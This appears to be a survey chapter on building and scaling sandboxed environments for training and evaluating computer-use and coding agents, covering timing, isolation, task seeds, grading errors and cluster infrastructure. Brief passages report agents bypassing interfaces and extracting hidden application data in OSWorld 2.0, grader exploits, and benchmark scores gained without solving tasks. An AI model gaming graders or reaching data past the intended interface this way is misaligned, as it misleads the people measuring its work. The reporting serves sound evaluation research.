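When the agent clicks "Submit", the environment goes through five steps:

1. The model receives a screenshot and writes an action, such as a click at the point (1240, 860).
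2. A program passes the action to the virtual machine, which delivers the click to whatever is now at that point.
3. The browser runs the page's code, which sends the claim to a web server.
4. The server stores the claim and replies, and the browser redraws the page.
5. The environment takes another screenshot and sends it to the model.

If the environment takes the screenshot before the server replies, the model sees the old form. It may treat the click as a miss and submit the claim again. In another rollout, the server might reply sooner, and the model would see a confirmation after taking the same action from the same state.

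The simplest remedy is a fixed pause. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 108 computer-use tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In its experiments, the environment paused for three seconds after every action. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when it could take only one at a time, so the pauses added about 16 minutes per task on average. A three-second pause is also too short if the server takes longer than that to reply.

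*WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for training web agents, waits for the page to finish loading instead. It modifies the browser's functions for sending requests so that they count the unanswered ones. The agent gets its next observation only after a quiet period, such as 500 milliseconds with no outstanding requests. If the page never becomes quiet, as might happen when it constantly checks for new messages, the agent gets an error. This method adapts to slow servers, but it can miss changes that don't use the network, such as some animations.

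The screen can also change between the first two steps, while the model is choosing its action. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to book a hotel on a page with a moving pop-up. The model finds the close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives. A longer pause after the click wouldn't help. An operator could freeze the virtual machine while the model chooses, but the agent would then get no practice with screens that keep changing, as they do on users' computers.

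In ten of the tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working, such as a chat message that changes a purchasing budget. If the message arrived at a fixed time, a fast rollout might finish before it and a slow one after it, so the two would be hard to compare fairly in training. Sending the message after a particular action would be more repeatable, but an agent that never took that action would never receive it.

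### Restored desktops, copied websites and live websites

Designers can restore a whole desktop from a saved state, host their own copies of websites, or let the agent use live websites:

| Design | What is repeatable | What drifts | What an action can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored desktop | Files, programs, settings and the starting screen | Timing, the clock and any outside website | The virtual machine, plus anything it can reach online |
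| Self-hosted websites | The site's code, accounts and starting data | Timing, and the data if rollouts share a server | The copied site's data and any rollout that shares it |
| Live websites | Little beyond the agent's own computer | Layouts, prices, search results and blocks on automated visitors | Real accounts, orders and messages |

OSWorld, released in 2024, tests agents on restored desktops. It has 369 tasks, each with a specified starting state and a program that checks the final state (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, *CUA-Sandbox*, 2026). In an experiment at Meta, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues recorded successful sequences of actions by Claude Opus 4.6 and replayed them with a script that took no input from the screen (*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2026). The script passed 71.1% of the tasks, slightly more than the model's 70.6%. This suggests that the restored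 desktops behave consistently, because a fixed list of clicks can only work that often if the buttons are in the same places each time.

OSWorld 2.0 combines restored desktops with 31 self-hosted websites. Each website stores its starting data in a file that task designers can edit and reload. The site uses a browser cookie to identify each agent and keep its data separate, so several agents can use one copy of the site at the same time. A reset restores the starting data for one agent and deletes any files that agent uploaded.

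The agents can also reach the open web, so search results can change between runs and an action could affect a real service. The designers renamed most of the copied sites, partly so that agents wouldn't confuse them with the originals. The Gmail copy became MailHub, for example, because an agent that closed the tab might otherwise go to the real Gmail.

Evaluations that use the same release of OSWorld 2.0 can still use different graders. AI models determine 11.53% of the total score and, in some tasks, simulate the user who answers the agent's questions. The benchmark's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes another agent system, used qwen3.7-plus with the same release and also ran its agent on that model. The two sets of scores are therefore not strictly comparable.

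WebArena is the best-known benchmark with self-hosted websites. Its 812 tasks use working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Graders check the result, such as whether a product has the right price, so an agent can take any route through the site. Agents that share a server can change each other's data, so each agent needs its own server.

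Live websites are the most realistic environments but the hardest to control. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web, and judged that five came from broken tasks. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, and then Google showed it a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors.

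Live sites may also contain text planted to mislead agents. Resetting the agent's computer won't cancel an order the agent has placed. Lu and colleagues did not run large-scale tests on live commercial sites because the sites' terms of service restrict automated use.

### Giving each agent its own website

WebServ gives each agent a container with its own copy of the website. The whole-file copying in Docker's layered filesystem, described earlier, is a serious drawback here. An online shop keeps its database in very large files, so changing one price can mean copying gigabytes. WebServ uses Incus, another container system, with filesystems that copy only the changed blocks. Lu and colleagues measured the following for WebArena's shop:

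| | Docker | WebServ |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 8.96 s | 1.78 s |
| Storage per copy | 6.78 GiB | 28 MiB |
| Memory per copy | 1.63 GiB | 1.74 GiB |

These results don't support Lu and colleagues' claims that WebServ starts in less than a second and that one machine can support thousands of rollouts. The measured launch took 1.78 seconds, and at 1.74 GiB per copy, their machine's 1,024 GiB of memory would hold fewer than 600 copies. They report running more than 200 at once.

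The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model in WebServ and tested it on 110 WebArena tasks. Imitating successful attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised its score from 24.5% to 54.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.3%. The second gain is three or four tasks, so it shows that reinforcement learning can run in WebServ but is weak evidence of how much the training helps.

### Sharing one running application

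Block-level copying saves storage but not memory, because every copy of the website still runs its own programs. CUA-Sandbox lets several agents share one running web server while keeping their data apart. Each agent's environment has a private "state capsule" that contains its databases, files, caches and login sessions. For environment $i$, the data visible to the agent are

$$V_i = b \oplus \delta_i$$

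where $b$ is the shared starting data, $\delta_i$ is the environment's own changes, and $\oplus$ means laying the changes over the starting data. Environments are isolated only if the sets of data they can write to, $W_i$ and $W_j$, never overlap:

$$W_i \cap W_j = \varnothing \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

Suppose two agents use a shared shop, and one adds a lamp to its cart. CUA-Sandbox attaches the environment's identity to the request, so the server writes the lamp to that agent's private data and the other agent's cart stays empty. Desktop programs need more separation, including a private display, settings and files.

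To reset an environment, CUA-Sandbox blocks new requests to it, waits for current ones to finish, prepares a clean capsule and switches to it in a single step. In 100 stress tests, this procedure never mixed old and new data, whereas an immediate switch mixed them every time.

Yan, Jiao and colleagues compared CUA-Sandbox with ordinary Docker environments, running eight at a time. VisualWebArena, one of the benchmarks they used, extends WebArena with tasks that involve images. Each cell gives the Docker result first:

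| Benchmark | Environments completed per second | Memory per environment | Added storage per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.116 → 0.258 | 2,103 → 464 MiB | 6,757 → 13 MiB |
| VisualWebArena | 0.220 → 0.936 | 329 → 188 MiB | 4,879 → 13 MiB |
| OSWorld | 0.291 → 0.895 | 2,654 → 837 MiB | 63 → 29 MiB |

The paper's headline claims are larger, at up to 6.2 times the throughput, 9.2 times less memory and 504 times less storage. They rest on VisualWebArena figures in the main text that differ from those in the table, which gives about 4.3, 1.7 and 390 times for that benchmark. Memory results for VisualWebArena with 4 and 16 environments, at about 16 MiB each, don't match either set. The savings on WebArena and OSWorld are therefore more reliable.

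In a separate test with eight web environments, most of the memory savings came from sharing the running programs. The application's programs used 15,560 MiB with Docker, 13,882 MiB with copy-on-write storage alone, and 3,261 MiB when the environments also shared the running programs.

Another experiment tested whether sharing affects agents' performance. Four models each attempted three benchmarks in both systems, and all twelve average scores were higher in CUA-Sandbox. If the system made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. The largest gap was 10 percentage points, from 24.4% to 34.4% for Muse-Glimmer-30B on OSWorld.

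These results suggest that sharing changed something, although the paper presents them as evidence that it preserves performance. One possible explanation is that Docker environments timed out more often, which would have lowered their scores because unresolved environment errors counted as failures. Scores from the two systems should not be compared directly until someone finds the cause.

The training results are more reassuring. Two versions of a small model, one trained in each system, were tested the same way, and their scores differed by 0.12 points on WebArena, 0 on VisualWebArena and 0.56 on OSWorld.

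Isolation in CUA-Sandbox depends on listing everything an agent can change. Each agent is supposed to get a private copy of anything that can't safely be shared. If the list omits a cache, for example, one agent's search results might appear in another's browser. A crash of the shared server would interrupt every environment using it, and an agent that took control of the server might reach the others' data. This arrangement suits ordinary office tasks better than tasks that involve attacking software.

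### Seeds that vary the task

The replay script's success on OSWorld shows a disadvantage of identical starting states: an agent can pass by memorising clicks. Suppose a model passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and someone records $k$ independent attempts. If the environment is fully deterministic, the probability of having a successful recording to replay is

$$1-(1-p_i)^k.$$

A model that passes a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing it at least once in three attempts. Replaying the recording of a successful attempt then passes the task every time.

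*AndroidWorld* (2024) reduces this risk by using a random seed to vary the details of each of its 116 tasks, which use 20 phone apps. One seed might produce a request to create a note called "Groceries", and another a note called "Travel plans". These details also determine the starting data and what the grader checks for.

Reusing a seed produces the same variant, but it doesn't make the apps deterministic, because the seed doesn't control the phone's clock or the timing of animations and background programs. To make the apps more predictable, AndroidWorld installs fixed versions, avoids apps that need a login, stores app data on the device, and runs setup and cleanup steps for each task.

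The device can also differ when the seed is the same. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes splitting AndroidWorld's tasks among three kinds of device, partly because the researchers' cloud emulators, which ran Android 14, could not support every task. Tasks that needed an adjustable clock or real Bluetooth ran on physical phones with Android 17, and tasks involving text messages or the camera ran on AndroidWorld's standard emulator.

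In group-based training, the seed should vary between groups but stay the same within each group, like the conditions discussed earlier. The same applies to deliberate disturbances, such as those that *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), an extension of AndroidWorld, introduces while the agent works.

D'Oro and colleagues also built DigiWorld, a benchmark with 15 simulated phone apps that varies the task details, stored data, visual theme and starting screen. The replay script passed 6.9% of DigiWorld's tasks, while the model it copied passed 45.7%. Changing only the theme shifted Claude's success rate by 16 percentage points on average. Some of that shift is chance, because results vary between repeated attempts even when nothing changes, but it suggests an agent trained on one version of an app may struggle with another.

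### Wrong verdicts and broken tasks

Dong, Ma and colleagues audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two AI models reviewed every failure, and two groups of people checked 104 of them, including all those where the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
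| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Overall, 15.3% of the failures were wrong verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In WebArena, the grader rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations. An OSWorld task called for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

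WorkArena, which uses the business platform ServiceNow, had no confirmed grading errors in 24 attempts, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of about 12%. Its graders check specific database records, which are less ambiguous than text. D'Oro and colleagues also classify WorkArena as unsandboxed, so a benchmark can grade accurately without isolating its environment.

These errors can noticeably lower scores. If a model passes 70% of OSWorld tasks and 14% of its failures are actually correct, its true score is about 74%, assuming no false passes, which the audit did not measure. D'Oro and colleagues cite another 2026 audit that achieved near-perfect scores on major benchmarks without solving any tasks.

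OSWorld 2.0's developers checked whether its graders accepted wrong results or rejected correct ones. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route, a grader that checks only the places along the way might accept a driving route. To find such errors, coding agents wrote tests designed to exploit the graders, and people examined attempts by several models.

Setup failures can make a large part of a benchmark unusable. D'Oro and colleagues could use only 96 of the 201 tasks in MobileWorld, another phone benchmark. A fault in the app made eight shopping tasks fail in every run with every model. Another 57 tasks relied on services that were unstable on the researchers' machines, and 40 needed outside services for which they had no credentials.

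DigiWorld checks each combination of task and data before using it. It confirms that the necessary records exist, such as a large enough balance for a payment. It then runs the grader on the starting state and removes any combination that already passes. The second check serves the same purpose as grading an empty patch in a coding task.

### Whether simulated applications can replace real ones

A simulated application can be a website rebuilt by hand or an AI model that predicts what the screen will show next. Simulation is harmless and often cheap to run. Yan, Jiao and colleagues object that it leaves out hidden state and real side effects, so agents trained in it may do worse on real software. They did not test this, and the objection applies less to hand-built copies than to predicted screens.

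A hand-built copy can contain hidden state, but only what its designers thought to include. In 43 of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, the agent has to work out information that the instructions don't give. For an expense claim, it must find the employee's details in an earlier report. But a real bank might freeze a suspicious payment or limit the number of transfers per day, and an agent trained on a copy without these rules wouldn't learn to handle them.

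A self-hosted copy of a website can also record the side effects of an agent's mistake without causing real harm. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a project to a self-hosted code repository without noticing that the project contained a secret key. A stranger could have found the key if the site had been public.

The cost savings are less certain. Running a copy of a bank's website costs little, but someone has to build it, fill it with consistent records and repair its graders. *OSWorld 2.0* describes expanding the benchmark as costly for these reasons. Having a model predict each screen avoids much of the programming, but the model may show "Payment sent" and later display the old balance. There is also no real database behind the screen, so the grader has no independent record to check.

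Agents may also learn to exploit features that exist only in self-hosted copies, as OSWorld 2.0 acknowledges. Across 216 attempts at the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about 33% and extracted an application's hidden data in about 14%. A real service may store its data differently or block such access.

The best compromise is often a real application with invented data. WebArena does this with the code-hosting software GitLab, and AndroidWorld does it with open-source phone apps. The agent deals with the application's real menus, errors and stored state, but its messages reach no real people. This works only when the operator can host the software, so services such as Gmail need a hand-built copy.

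Simulated applications can replace real ones for much of training, but an agent that succeeds in a copy may still fail in the original. An operator could check for this by running a few supervised tasks on the real service, with test accounts and the service owner's permission.

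## Running thousands of sandboxes at once

Training requires running many copies of an environment, such as a repository or a simulated bank, at the same time. Overloading the machines that run them can change the results. For example, the tests for a correct patch can time out because the machine is busy.

Non-interference means that a rollout's result doesn't depend on which other rollouts are running. Because the model samples its commands at random, the condition applies to probabilities and not to single results. If $r_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$ and $S$ is the set of rollouts running alongside it, then

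$$P(r_i = 1 \mid S) = P(r_i = 1 \mid \varnothing)$$

for every set $S$ that the operator allows. The condition permits some delay. A sandbox that starts a minute late does no harm if its rollout then goes as it would have gone alone. Delay matters when it pushes a rollout past a time limit, or when training uses whichever rollouts finish first.

| What sandboxes share | How one rollout can affect another | Usual remedy |
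|---|---|---|
| Ports and files | Two servers need the same port, or two programs overwrite one file | Separate network and file namespaces |
| Processor | Tests slow down and exceed their time limit | Limits and priorities |
| Memory | The machine runs out and the kernel kills a program | Limits and reserved memory |
| Image downloads | Downloads saturate the disk and the network | Loading images on demand |
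| Network addresses | New sandboxes wait for an address | Spreading sandboxes over more machines |
| Schedulers and other creation services | Requests time out | Pacing |
| Total capacity | Abandoned sandboxes take up space | Cleanup |

Shared ports can produce a false pass as well as a failure. Suppose two rollouts have private directories but share the host's network, and each tests its parser through a web server on port 8000. The second server can't start because the port is taken. The second rollout's test may then reach the first rollout's server and pass because of the first rollout's repair. Running each rollout in a container or virtual machine with its own network stack prevents this.

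### Demand that arrives in bursts

Yan and colleagues created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. In one of their four campaigns, they created an average of 1.8 sandboxes a second, but the rate reached 132 in one second when two runs started together.

DSec is larger. According to Huang and colleagues, one unit runs about 380,000 sandboxes at once at its peak and can create more than 5,000 a second. Its 3 million sandboxes a day average 35 a second, so the peak rate is over 140 times the average.

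Demand for sandboxes peaks at the start of each job and would overload a cluster sized for the average, but a cluster sized for the peak would leave many machines idle at other times. When DSec's own machines are more than 80% utilised, it sends part of the new demand to rented cloud machines. It sends only container tasks whose images are in a 30 TB collection that the operators have already copied to the cloud. That collection covers the image files that 70% of container tasks use.

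Sandboxes also hold their resources for a long time. The median container on DSec lasts 17.4 minutes, and 1% last more than three hours. In sampled rollouts on Sandman, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model to write its next command.

### How many sandboxes fit on a machine

Sandman reserves everything its sandboxes request, which limits the smaller machine mentioned earlier to 21 of them. That machine has 96 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory, and a typical sandbox requests two processors and 8 GiB. Simple division gives 48 sandboxes by processor and 24 by memory, but the machine's own software needs some of both. In practice, 46 fit by processor and 21 by memory, so the machine holds

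$$\min(46, 21) = 21.$$

These 21 sandboxes reserve 42 processors. Most of the other 54 stay idle unless smaller jobs can use them. An operator who planned capacity by processors alone would expect more than twice as many sandboxes as the machine can hold.

Even the reserved resources are mostly idle. In a sample of 198 sandboxes, average use was 10.5% of the requested processor capacity and 1.9% of the requested memory. At those rates, 21 sandboxes would keep about four processors busy and use about 3 GiB of memory.

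DSec reduces this waste through overcommitment, which means promising sandboxes more resources in total than the machine has. At its peak, it runs 380,000 sandboxes on about 30,000 processor cores and 250 TB of memory, or one core for every 13 sandboxes and about 0.66 GB of memory for each. Overcommitment works least well when many rollouts reach their tests at the same time. Memory is riskier to overcommit than processor time because a memory shortage can kill programs, while a processor shortage slows them down.

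Slowing down is also harmful. Huang and colleagues measured a chess program that needed quick responses while other work ran on the same machine. When the other work used half the machine's capacity, each chess step took 45.2% longer. Giving the other work the lowest priority improved this by at most 3.4%, because each processor core runs two threads at once and a low-priority thread still competes for the core's circuits.

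Huang and colleagues then used core scheduling, a Linux feature that kept unrelated work off the cores running the chess program. This cut the slowdown to 17.3%. They consider the remaining slowdown tolerable and attribute most of it to lower clock speeds under load and competition for shared cache and memory bandwidth.

Whether the slowdown is tolerable depends on how close a task runs to its time limit. If the same slowdowns applied, a test that takes 50 seconds alone would take 59 seconds with these controls and 73 without them. Under a 60-second limit, it would time out without the controls but finish with them.

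### Pacing requests

Creating a sandbox on Kubernetes depends on several shared services. The API server receives the request, programs called admission webhooks check or modify it, the scheduler chooses a machine, and a network plugin assigns an address. If any of these is overloaded, creation fails even if the cluster has free processors.

At Amazon, an evaluation sent requests without pacing them, which overloaded the webhooks and disrupted other jobs. Yan and colleagues estimate the loss at no more than 973 to 1,145 GPU-hours. The team increased the number of copies of the webhook service from one to three and began pacing requests.

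Sandman paces requests with a token bucket. The bucket refills at a fixed rate, each creation uses one token, and requests wait when the bucket is empty. The bucket's size limits bursts, and its refill rate limits sustained traffic. At 10 creations a second, for example, 1,000 simultaneous requests take about 100 seconds to send, so the median request waits about 50 seconds. When the cluster rejects a request because it is overloaded, Sandman retries after a randomised delay so the rejected requests don't all return together.

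Retrying without pacing is much less effective. Yan and colleagues sent bursts of 10,000 requests to agent-sandbox, an open-source sandbox manager for Kubernetes, from 16 client programs:

| Client settings | Usable sandboxes | Left running when the clients exited |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,124 | 2,570 |
| With retries | 6,459 | 2,913 |
| With retries and pacing | 10,000 | 0 |

The researchers ran each setting once, but the differences are large. The evidence that Sandman itself is faster is weaker. Sandman delivered all 10,000 sandboxes in 308 seconds, compared with 547 for agent-sandbox with pacing, retries and spreading. But in repeated runs with different settings, the times overlapped, at 237–282 seconds for Sandman and 259–301 for agent-sandbox. The researchers also spent more effort tuning their own system.

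Sandman limits how fast each job creates sandboxes but not the total rate across jobs. Ten jobs that each create 20 sandboxes a second add up to 200 a second, and earlier versions of Sandman had failed requests at 100 to 200 a second. A shared limit would cap the total rate, but a fault in it could delay every job.

Jobs can also interfere with each other through default settings. Kubernetes normally gives each new container environment variables that describe the network services in its part of the cluster. Another group's agents had created 3,187 of these services, so Yan and colleagues estimate that each new container received about 23,400 variables. Commands ran faster after they turned the feature off.

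### Spreading sandboxes over machines

Every sandbox in Amazon's cluster needs its own network address, and each machine keeps only a small stock of spare ones. If the scheduler sends hundreds of sandboxes to a few machines, perhaps because those machines already store the image, new sandboxes have to wait for addresses. Sandman therefore requests a roughly equal number of sandboxes on each machine, although the scheduler may override the request.

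Yan and colleagues compared this with the default by creating two batches of 1,000 sandboxes, at 10 a second, with 375 machines available:

| | Spread | Default placement |
|---|---|---|
| Most sandboxes from the batch on one machine | 3 | 65 |
| Sandboxes whose first address assignment failed | 0 | 254 |
| Time within which 99% were ready | 8 s | 57 s |
| Median wait, including pacing | 56.2 s | 61.8 s |

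All the sandboxes eventually became ready. The typical request gained only about five seconds, because pacing accounted for most of the wait, but the slowest requests gained much more.

This was a single pair of batches, with the spread batch run first, so conditions in the cluster may have changed between them. The researchers had planned twelve batches but stopped after two under a rule meant to protect other users' jobs. The spread batch was also at a disadvantage because 263 machines had to download the image, while the default batch used only machines that already had it. The result fits the explanation about addresses, but one pair can't show how large the benefit usually is.

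Spreading sandboxes out doesn't create more addresses. In a separate test, Sandman ran 11,858 sandboxes at once, each with only a tenth of a processor and 128 MiB of memory. Yan and colleagues stopped at 12,000 requests to leave enough addresses for other jobs.

DSec spreads its load by sampling a few suitable machines at random and choosing the least loaded of them. Load reports are always slightly out of date, so if DSec chose the least loaded machine in the whole cluster, a burst would send thousands of requests to the same machine before its next report. DSec's scheduler also counts its own recent placements, and a program on each machine can still reject a sandbox that wouldn't fit.

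### Loading images on demand

A burst of new sandboxes can also trigger a burst of downloads. The images and other environment files used on DSec in one week totaled more than 130 TB, far more than one machine can store. Keeping popular images on each machine helps little, because half of the container images in a job serve three or fewer sandboxes.

In Huang and colleagues' samples from five programming languages, sandboxes read only 4.2% to 13.3% of the data in their images. DSec therefore starts a sandbox without downloading its image and fetches data from shared storage when a program reads it. It keeps the list of files on the local disk where it can, because looking up file names takes many small reads, which the shared storage handles poorly. Everything the sandbox writes also stays on the local disk.

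In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes with on-demand loading, the same as when every image was already on the machines. With full downloads, they took over 60 minutes. On-demand loading also wrote 57% less data to disk, which leaves more disk capacity for sandboxes that are already running tests.

Du and colleagues found a smaller gain in typical startup time. Across 100 images from SWE-bench Verified, on-demand loading cut the median from 2.66 to 1.57 seconds, but it made the slowest start 23 times faster. Network traffic fell from 21.6 GB to 1.59 GB.

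With on-demand loading, a program waits the first time it reads a file, possibly during a timed test. A storage failure could also interrupt running sandboxes. Sandman doesn't use on-demand loading because every machine would need additional software.

### Sandboxes that outlive their requests

If a training program requests a sandbox, times out and requests another, Kubernetes may create both because it had already accepted the first request. The first sandbox then sits unused but still takes up capacity, which slows later requests and makes more of them time out.

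In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the system shut down, at least 4,181 more than the agents could have been using. Sandman now handles an abandoned request in four steps:

1. It keeps tracking the request after the caller gives up. If the sandbox appears later, Sandman deletes it or saves it for another rollout.
2. If Kubernetes returns an error, Sandman checks whether the sandbox exists anyway, because the error may have come after Kubernetes stored the request.
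3. Before deleting a sandbox found this way, it compares a random identifier, so that it doesn't delete another job's sandbox with the same name.
4. It repeats each deletion until Kubernetes confirms it.

As a fallback, Kubernetes deletes any remaining sandboxes when it deletes the container that runs the training program.

Yan and colleagues tested cleanup by sending 300 requests to create sandboxes and scheduling cancellations at random times. Sandman and agent-sandbox left nothing behind. OpenSandbox, another open-source system, left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests. The researchers had set its sandboxes to last four hours instead of the default ten minutes, so most would have disappeared sooner in normal use.

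DSec also stops each sandbox after a time limit and frees its resources. This catches leaks that nobody anticipated, but a limit that is too short will end legitimate long rollouts. Sandman doesn't regularly search for sandboxes without an owner, so it could still miss a kind of leak its developers haven't seen. Using both methods would be safer.

### Handling infrastructure failures

An infrastructure failure is a rollout that fails because of the system running it, not the agent's work. Giving it a reward of 0 would push the model away from commands that may have been correct, as in the earlier example of the missing library. Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight lose their sandboxes, and three of the other six pass. If the lost rollouts count as zeros, each gets an advantage of −0.77.

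Zeros can also mislead the people running the training. Du and colleagues describe a run in which the validation reward, measured on tasks outside the training set, fell from 0.556 to 0.150, as if the model had got much worse. The fault was in the task setup, and only 60 of 172 rollouts had reached grading.

The training system can instead retry the failed step, resample the task with a new rollout, or exclude the rollout from the update. Retrying is best for grading, because the patch is already stored and a new sandbox can test it. Amazon's training program retries failures that it recognises as infrastructure failures and resamples if it still has no verdict. Failed tests and patches that can't be applied still get 0. Du and colleagues exclude lost rollouts from both the group average and the update, so in the example above the three passes would get +1 and the three failures −1.

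Retries help less when failures have a common cause. In one of Sandman's campaigns, 8.8% of attempts failed. If the failures had been independent, about 0.8% of requests would have failed twice. The actual figure was up to 3.3%, because nearly all the failures came from unreachable webhooks, and a second attempt often ran into the same outage. Pausing new rollouts until the service recovers would probably work better than retrying immediately.

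Excluding lost rollouts is unbiased only if the chance of losing one doesn't depend on the task or the agent's actions. Du and colleagues used the same sandbox system with three agent programs, but excluded 2.4% of rollouts with OpenHands SDK, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code. Timeouts were the main cause with Claude Code. A rollout can time out because its machine is slow or because the agent chose slow commands.

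Suppose half of an agent's rollouts run the full test suite before submitting and half don't, and both approaches pass equally often. If a crowded cluster loses half of the careful rollouts and none of the quick ones, the share of careful rollouts in the training data is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The update then reinforces the quick approach twice as often. Resampling doesn't fix this, because the replacements go through the same filter. Scoring the lost rollouts as 0 would be worse, since it would penalise careful work.

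Excluding too many failed runs from training is also a mistake. If the training system treats every timeout as an infrastructure failure, an agent that starts a program that never ends gets no penalty for it. One useful test is whether other sandboxes on the same machine failed at the same time, which suggests an infrastructure failure.

Whole tasks can disappear in the same way. In a check of 280 tasks, Yan and colleagues allowed 120 seconds for each sandbox to become ready, including the image download, and nine tasks got no verdict. Dropping those nine from the training data would have excluded them for slow downloads rather than bad tests. Sandman now supports a separate time limit for each job.

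It is unclear how much removing tasks affects the trained model. In six pairs of training runs, Yan and colleagues compared their original grading system with one that first removed three unsuitable tasks, which had supplied 2.5% of the original system's graded results. Models trained with the new system scored 2.33 percentage points lower on held-out tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 4.22 points. The new system also reused sandboxes and added authentication, so the experiment can't show which change, if any, caused the lower scores.

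Lost rollouts distort evaluations too. Du and colleagues evaluated the same starting model four times and got scores up to 2.4 points apart when they counted lost rollouts as failures. When they counted only the tasks that had run, the scores agreed to within 0.8 points. A benchmark report should give the number of lost rollouts next to the score, and a training system should record losses by task, agent program and duration so that operators can notice patterns.

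### What warm pools gain and cost

A warm pool is a set of sandboxes that the operator starts before the training system requests them. The system then gets one after a quick health check instead of waiting for a new one to start. Each warm sandbox holds a particular image, so it can't serve a task that needs a different one. Sandman's runs used between 24 and 88 images each, and a pool needs enough sandboxes with each image to cover a burst of requests.

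Yan and colleagues compared three pairs of training runs that differed only in whether the grading sandboxes came from a warm pool. The pool reduced the average wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds. It also raised the processor-hours reserved for all sandboxes to 2.46 times the amount reserved without the pool, mostly because warm sandboxes sat idle. This ratio ranged from 2.34 to 2.62 across the three pairs.

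The benefit to training is much less clear. Runs with the pool reached step 24 9.4% sooner, but in two of the three pairs, most of the difference came from a first step that was about 400 seconds shorter, far more than the pool could have saved. Over the remaining steps, the average step was 8.7 seconds shorter with the pool (95% confidence interval: 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer). A normal step took about 161 seconds, and three pairs were only enough to reliably detect changes of about 39 seconds or more. The experiment therefore did not establish a steady speed-up, but it could have missed a modest one.

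A large gain was unlikely because Sandman's training is asynchronous, so the GPUs can work on other rollouts while one waits for grading. Waiting for a grading sandbox took up 6.0% of each training step without the pool and 2.0% with it. Even if all of that difference became faster training, the gain would be about 4%.

The pool could easily cost as much as it saves. In three of the campaigns, the sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. Multiplying the sandbox cost by 2.46 would add about 2.5–5.8% of the GPU cost. This comparison is rough because the cost estimates come from different runs and use list prices.

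The pool in the experiment kept unused sandboxes for 35 minutes. In a replay of the recorded requests with a five-minute limit, the pool still served about 95–98% of requests immediately, with roughly half the idle time. A pool that is too small can be worse than no pool. In the six-pair experiment above, the pool had a maximum of 32 sandboxes and refilled slowly, so half of the gradings had to wait for a new sandbox, typically for 39 seconds.

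Sandman creates sandboxes on demand by default, which seems right for long rollouts in asynchronous training. Warm pools make more sense when rollouts are short or when the GPUs must wait for every sandbox.

### The rollout infrastructure tax

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger case for fast sandboxes. Their "tax" is the time that running the environment adds to a rollout, not counting the model's own computation or the calculation of the reward. For a rollout with $S$ commands, it is

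$$T_{\text{create}} + T_{\text{ready}} + \sum_{i=1}^{S} T_{\text{action},i} + T_{\text{orchestration}}$$

where the terms are the time to create the sandbox, make it ready, run each command and coordinate the work. The researchers ran fixed sequences of commands in single containers, hosted sandboxes, Kubernetes containers and cloud virtual machines, with 100 trials of each configuration.

For a trivial command, the slowest cold start took up to 110 times as long as the fastest. For a task that downloaded a repository, applied a patch and ran tests, cloud virtual machines and hosted sandboxes differed by a factor of only about 1.9, because the work took most of the time. A sequence of 150 commands took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 seconds on the slowest. Over a million rollouts, that difference adds up to 5,316 hours of sandbox time.

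All five authors work at Daytona, which provides sandboxes for running AI-generated code, and hosted sandboxes had the fastest cold starts in their tests. That is a reason to want the tests repeated independently, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Yan and colleagues also evaluated their own employer's system, but they report several results that don't favour it.

The extra 5,316 hours would cost about $1,200 at the list price that Yan and colleagues use, which is $4.75 an hour for a machine that holds 21 sandboxes. The GPUs for Sandman's four campaigns, which created about 1.2 million sandboxes for rollouts, would cost about $430,000 at list prices. The extra time matters mainly when it leaves GPUs idle, and Graviet and colleagues did not measure that idle time.

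Their estimate also multiplies the time for one rollout by the number of rollouts, so it leaves out the queues and address shortages that appear when thousands start at once. The actual overhead during a burst could be much higher.

Graviet and colleagues recommend warm pools, in which the scheduler sends each rollout to an idle sandbox that already has the right image, repository or packages. This would shorten the wait, but they did not test whether warm pools speed up training or how much idle capacity they need. Sandman's results are a reason to check both before adopting warm pools.

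Their point about the time per command is more persuasive for long rollouts. An extra 100 milliseconds on each of 150 commands adds 15 seconds to a rollout. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a command that does nothing took a median of 2.0 milliseconds on Sandman, 14.3 on agent-sandbox and 203.5 on OpenSandbox. Over 150 commands, that is 0.3, 2.1 and 30.5 seconds. Startup times alone would not have shown this difference, because OpenSandbox delivered a burst of 1,024 sandboxes about as quickly as the other two.
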